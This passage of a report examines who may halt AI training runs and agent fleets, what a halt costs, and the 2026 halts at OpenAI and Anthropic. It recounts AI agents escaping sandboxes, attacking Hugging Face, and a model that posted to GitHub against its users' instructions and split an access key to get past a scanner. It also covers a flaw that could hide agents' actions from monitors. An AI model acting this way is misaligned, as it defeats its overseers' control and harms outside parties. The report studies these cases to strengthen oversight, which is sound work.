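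Random halts test only the stop mechanism. To test whether operators will decide to use it, the team can put a false total into a practice batch and time how long the operator on duty takes to halt the agent. One or two successes are weak evidence, because a stop that fails one time in ten will still pass ten drills in a row 35% of the time and thirty in a row about 4% of the time. Every operator should take a turn, including those on nights and weekends, when there may be nobody else to ask.

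## Who may halt a training run or a whole fleet of agents

Wrongly pausing an AI agent that handles refunds delays some customers' money, but wrongly pausing a training run, the weeks or months of computation that produce a new AI model, leaves thousands of expensive chips idle and may delay a product the company has promised. Companies therefore have a reason to let only senior people halt training runs, although junior staff often see the first signs of trouble.

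### A halt that any technical employee can start

Hastings-Woodhouse's proposal is for an imagined US government project to build AI that matches or exceeds people at all mental tasks. Any member of the technical staff, whatever their rank, can have a training run halted immediately if they suspect an extreme and imminent risk, such as a model trying to break out of its training environment. They tell a single contact, who must carry out the halt. Senior staff take turns as the contact, and whoever is on duty stays away from the model in case it has learned to manipulate people.

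Prolonging a halt takes more approval than starting one. In her example, staff justify it within an hour to the teams responsible for compliance and risk. If the threat looks credible, the matter goes to the project's board and a senior government official within several more hours. The board decides whether to resume unless someone lower down has already settled the question. At an assumed price of $2.50 per chip-hour, a run on 100,000 chips would lose $250,000 for each hour of this:

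| Time since the halt began | Who is involved | Cost of idle chips so far |
|---|---|---|
| A few minutes | The employee and the contact | Under $25,000 |
| 1 hour | The compliance and risk teams | $250,000 |
| 6 hours | The board and a senior official | $1.5 million |
| 1 day | The board | $6 million |

Before training resumes, the technical team must present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough for a particular use. Hastings-Woodhouse takes the idea from industries such as nuclear power, where American reactor designers must show that they expect a large core meltdown less than once in 10,000 years. She would also require a safety case at planned stages, such as before staff start using a new model. Two-thirds of the board, or some other large majority, would have to accept it.

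Hastings-Woodhouse cites Toyota's cord as a precedent but wrongly describes every pull as stopping production, and her design has no equivalent of the yellow light. An employee puzzled by a reading can use the design's separate channels for emergencies and dissent, but these lead to the project's leaders, not to a colleague who could come and look. If the contact doesn't answer, the run continues, whereas Toyota's line would stop. A deputy would help, as would software that halts the run when nobody responds within a few minutes.

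### Sabotage, false alarms and competition

An employee who wants to slow the project down, perhaps on behalf of a foreign government, could pretend to be worried about safety. Hastings-Woodhouse replies that any halt of more than an hour would need senior approval, which limits the damage from a single false alarm. She also considers a weaker rule under which staff could only request a halt, and the compliance or risk team would quickly review the request. That might be enough if dangers develop slowly, but she thinks it would be hard to rule out a model becoming uncontrollable within hours or even minutes.

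Calling a halt is also a poor method of sabotage. Everyone can see it, the contact knows who asked for it, and the run can restart from its last checkpoint. A saboteur with technical access could probably do more damage by quietly corrupting the training data.

Honest mistakes are likely to be more common. Hastings-Woodhouse does not discuss them separately, but the one-hour limit also reduces the time they waste. Suppose 500 employees have this power and each raises one false alarm every two years. If each of the resulting 250 halts a year causes an hour of idle time and the loss of 15 minutes of work, the project loses about 312 hours, or 3.6% of the year. Toyota plans to lose about 5% of its working time to stops.

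If every restart required a safety case, a single false alarm could stop a project indefinitely, because Hastings-Woodhouse believes nobody can yet produce a full safety case for models far more advanced than today's. She partly avoids this problem by letting people settle concerns at a lower level, but the rule should explicitly allow a short written explanation when an odd reading turns out to be a broken sensor, and require a safety case when the halt has uncovered a dangerous ability or an attempt to escape.

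Hastings-Woodhouse's answer to competition depends on the government running the project. She expects competition to undermine even well-written company commitments, and cites a clause in Anthropic's policy that let the company lower its required safeguards if a less cautious developer was overtaking it. A single national project could set one threshold without worrying about domestic rivals, but she acknowledges that fear of foreign rivals could lead it to accept some risk of catastrophe. She proposes a team to track other countries' progress and prepare for diplomacy, along with research into ways of verifying international limits. These measures might eventually make a long halt bearable, but a private company cannot adopt most of them by itself.

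### What it costs to stop a run

The $250,000 an hour covers only the idle chips. An immediate halt also loses the work done since the last checkpoint. If the run saves a checkpoint every 30 minutes, that is 15 minutes of work on average, worth $62,500. Waiting for the next checkpoint avoids that loss but lets the run continue for another 15 minutes on average.

Whether that wait is acceptable depends on what the model can do in the meantime. In the first phase of training, a language model usually learns to predict text and has no tools, so waiting is almost always safe. During reinforcement learning, it may be running programs and probing a network. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that took about an hour to find a way out of its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. If someone notices such an attempt 50 minutes in,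 another 15 minutes is too long. The team can avoid most of this dilemma by cutting off the model's tools immediately, then saving the training progress before stopping the chips.

Even the more expensive option, an immediate stop followed by an hour of idle time, costs $312,500, which is little compared with the cost of a serious incident. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), experts estimated that OpenAI spent between $4 million and $15 million on computing alone to investigate its agents' attack on Hugging Face. By the factory rule, a halt certain to prevent such an attack would be worth calling if the probability of the attack were about 8% on the lower estimate, or 2% on the higher one. Those thresholds leave out the harm to Hugging Face and the cost of the long pauses that followed.

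A smaller halt can be justified by an even lower probability. If the suspicious agents were using 1,000 chips for a test, stopping them for an hour would cost $2,500, and a chance of less than one in a thousand would be enough.

Leaving the chips idle for a two-week halt would cost $84 million at the assumed price. A company can reduce this cost by giving the chips other work, provided that it has a suitable job ready, the halt will last long enough to justify loading that job, and investigators don't need the machines left as they are. The other job must also be safe from whatever caused the halt. The chips can train another model if one has behaved badly, but if the sandbox has a hole in it, every job that runs in the same kind of sandbox has to wait.

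OpenAI encountered the second problem in August 2026. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that smaller training runs continued, but many jobs involving the company's new model, Astra, had to wait until engineers moved them to a more secure environment. OpenAI moved safety research first. It referred to "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no amount.

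In the same post, OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing as the work it monitors. If all 100,000 chips were doing such work, monitoring would cost another $50,000 an hour. Over a day, that equals the cost of leaving the chips idle for nearly five hours. A company that pays that much to detect problems can afford to lose an occasional hour to a false alarm.

### The halts of 2026

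Several large halts took place between spring and autumn 2026, mostly after a model had done something it should not have been able to do.

| Halt | Trigger | Who decided | What stopped | How long | Condition for restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's long-running model | It got round limits on its access | OpenAI | Internal use of the model | Length not given; use resumed some weeks before 20 July | New tests and a new monitor |
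| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | A method of bypassing the safeguards | The US government, then Anthropic | All access to both models | 12 June to 1 July | A filter that blocked the bypass |
| OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack | Agents broke into another company | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models for release | Two weeks; the largest run waited until 28 August | Stronger isolation and monitoring |
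| Astra | OpenAI could not rule out critical hacking ability | OpenAI, under its own framework | Work that fell below a stricter security standard | From 7 August, varying by job | Each job had to meet the standard |
| OpenAI in September | A research model reached the internet | OpenAI | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days, to 1 October | Attack tests and repairs |

Anthropic reported in a post of 31 August 2026 that it had also halted external tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks.

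Only the Astra halt began with a suspicion about what a model could do. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its written policy on dangerous capabilities, required the company to slow development until it had suitable safeguards. Being unable to rule out a dangerous capability is a low threshold, much closer to a Toyota worker's reason for pulling the cord than to the imminent danger that the offshore rule requires. The suspicion was correct, as OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that further testing put the model in the critical category. Because the written policy had already made doubt sufficient grounds for a halt, nobody had to defend the decision as a personal judgement.

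Users told OpenAI's long-running model to post an experiment's results only on the company's internal chat, but the experiment's public instructions asked for them on the code-sharing site GitHub. The model got out of its sandbox and posted them on GitHub. In another case, a scanner blocked the model from using an access key, so it split the key in two and reassembled it later. OpenAI turned such failures into tests, trained the model to remember instructions for longer, and added a monitor that can pause a session until the user has reviewed it. When the company replayed a small set of the old cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour and missed only incidents that OpenAI judged minor.

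### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

The Fable 5 halt went far beyond what the government had ordered. Anthropic released the model to the public on 9 June. It was the same model as Claude Mythos 5, which only selected organisations could use, but with filters that passed questions about hacking, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so everyone lost access.

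According to Perez, the government cited a demonstrated way to bypass the filters but published no specific finding about national security. Anthropic objected that the method was narrow and already known, that other public models had similar abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. The company accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a legal process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Access returned in stages after Anthropic trained a filter to block the bypass.

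If the bypass was the real concern, nationality was a poor way to limit the halt, because an American could use the bypass just as well. Halting requests about hacking would have matched the problem more closely without interrupting everyone else's work. A company that wants to be able to halt only some of its users might sort them by country, customer type or the tools they use, but each method needs records that take longer than an afternoon to collect.

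### Stopping every copy

A company that wants to halt a whole fleet has to know where all its agents are running. In its technical report on the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI says it stopped the ExploitGym hacking test on 20 July. By 23 July, staff believed they had shut down all work involving the family of research models responsible. Six days later, they found another, little-used version and shut that down too.

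No agent is known to have misused that version in the meantime, but the delay would matter in a faster emergency. OpenAI is now building tools that can find and halt tests across the company by type of work, type of agent or task. These tools can only find what is on the company's list of what it runs, so a drill should include a few obscure copies and check that the halt reaches them.

### Who judges that it is safe to restart

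OpenAI's first restart that summer came too early. On 5 July its staff found that agents had taken control of Artifactory, an internal service that supplied the agents with software. Staff took the service offline, blocked the routes they knew about and resumed the hacking tests on 7 July. The next day agents, which were still looking for holes, reached the public internet through a different flaw.

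In September, the company set itself a harder condition for resuming training. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, it first had teams of agents try to break out of the restricted environments. Some escaped, moved between systems and reached the internet, and OpenAI repaired the weaknesses they had used. It reported finding no route that an agent could trivially exploit while hiding from the company's monitors. This is much better evidence than a list of completed repairs, although the same company ran the tests, judged the results and benefited from restarting.

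On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, two non-profits that study AI risks, disclosed further weaknesses they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that one of the flaws could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched every flaw that affected the safeguards on its released products, but METR and Redwood had not verified the repairs. Hastings-Woodhouse's board would face the same difficulty if it received a safety case written by the team that wanted to restart. It would need its own experts, or outsiders with enough access, to check the team's claims.

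### Who inside a company can call a halt

On 27 June, two weeks before agents broke into Hugging Face, a security tool at OpenAI detected an agent searching the company's research network for ways in. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym test and found that agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

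Stopping one test for an hour would have caused little disruption, and the responders had noticed something that should not have been possible. But the test was supposed to make agents hack, so hacking may have looked normal. OpenAI later conceded that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. It also found that leaders responsible for incident response had not understood in early July how important the agents' message board was.

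Under OpenAI's new 30-minute rule, uncertainty leads to a halt, which corrects the error of 27 June. A serious alert pages the safety, security and research teams at any hour, and the people paged can also end the experiment outright. OpenAI is working on software that would end a test if nobody answers the page.

The rule still falls short of Hastings-Woodhouse's proposal. It lets people who have received an alert call a halt, while an ordinary researcher who notices something odd can report it for others to assess. When OpenAI published the technical report in August, it was still working out who may pause work, isolate systems and approve a restart. It is unclear whether any other leading company lets every technical employee halt a run.

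Automatic monitoring can't fully replace employees' power to halt AI agents. Axios reports a test in which Anthropic ran its monitor ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks. The monitor never caught 20 of the attacks, and it caught only eight all ten times. An employee may recognise some of the attacks that the monitor misses, just as a Toyota worker notices faults that no sensor was designed to detect.

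Employees also have to believe that speaking up is safe. In early October OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The company said they had broken its rules on sensitive information and denied firing them for raising concerns. The researchers dispute this, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, and say they had warned internally about designs that could make models harder to understand or control. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* quotes Wang's fear that employees "will be too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on".

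None of the three had called a halt, and outsiders can't tell which account is right. Colleagues may still draw their own conclusions, as workers do when they see how a supervisor treats the last person who pulled the cord. A company in this position has to do more than promise not to punish people for halts. It could publish how many halts junior staff called in the past year, how many were false alarms, and whether the callers still work there.

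### The price of stopping alone

A company that pauses by itself also risks losing customers and its technical lead. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a two-week pause costs $84 million in idle chips and prevents an expected loss of $200 million, which makes it clearly worthwhile. If a competitor keeps going and takes $300 million of business in the meantime, the pause costs the company $384 million, more than it saves. The pause still makes sense for everyone taken together, because those sales have only moved from one firm to another. Competition can therefore make a company refuse a halt that it would accept if its rivals stopped too.

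Hastings-Woodhouse notes that an earlier version of Anthropic's policy implied that the company would pause development or release if its models' abilities outgrew its evidence that they were safe. In February 2026, Semafor reported that Anthropic had dropped this pledge and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A company with a long lead can stop for a few weeks and still be ahead. The new policy therefore permits a pause when pausing would hurt Anthropic least, but gives no assurance of one when several companies are level and each has the most reason to cut corners.

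A public halt can also embarrass the company that calls it. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that after OpenAI announced its two-week pause, Anthropic said its own guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause. Anthropic reported its own halts less than two weeks later. If competitors treat a pause as proof of poor work, companies will learn to pause without announcing it or to avoid pausing altogether.

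Competition does not rule out every halt, since OpenAI unilaterally stopped important work in both August and September. But those pauses lasted weeks, left its products on sale and followed incidents that had already damaged its reputation, so they are weak evidence that a company would stop for months because of a suspicion while its rivals carried on.

Some people in the industry want companies to stop together, so that stopping puts each at less of a disadvantage. In July 2026, 1,293 employees of leading AI companies called for an international capacity to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside the companies and coordinating checks on what new models can do. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the idea the same day. Perez points out that such proposals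 address the pace of development but not who may stop a system that is already running. A company can decide this for its own staff without waiting for an agreement, since a one-hour halt gives a competitor almost no advantage.
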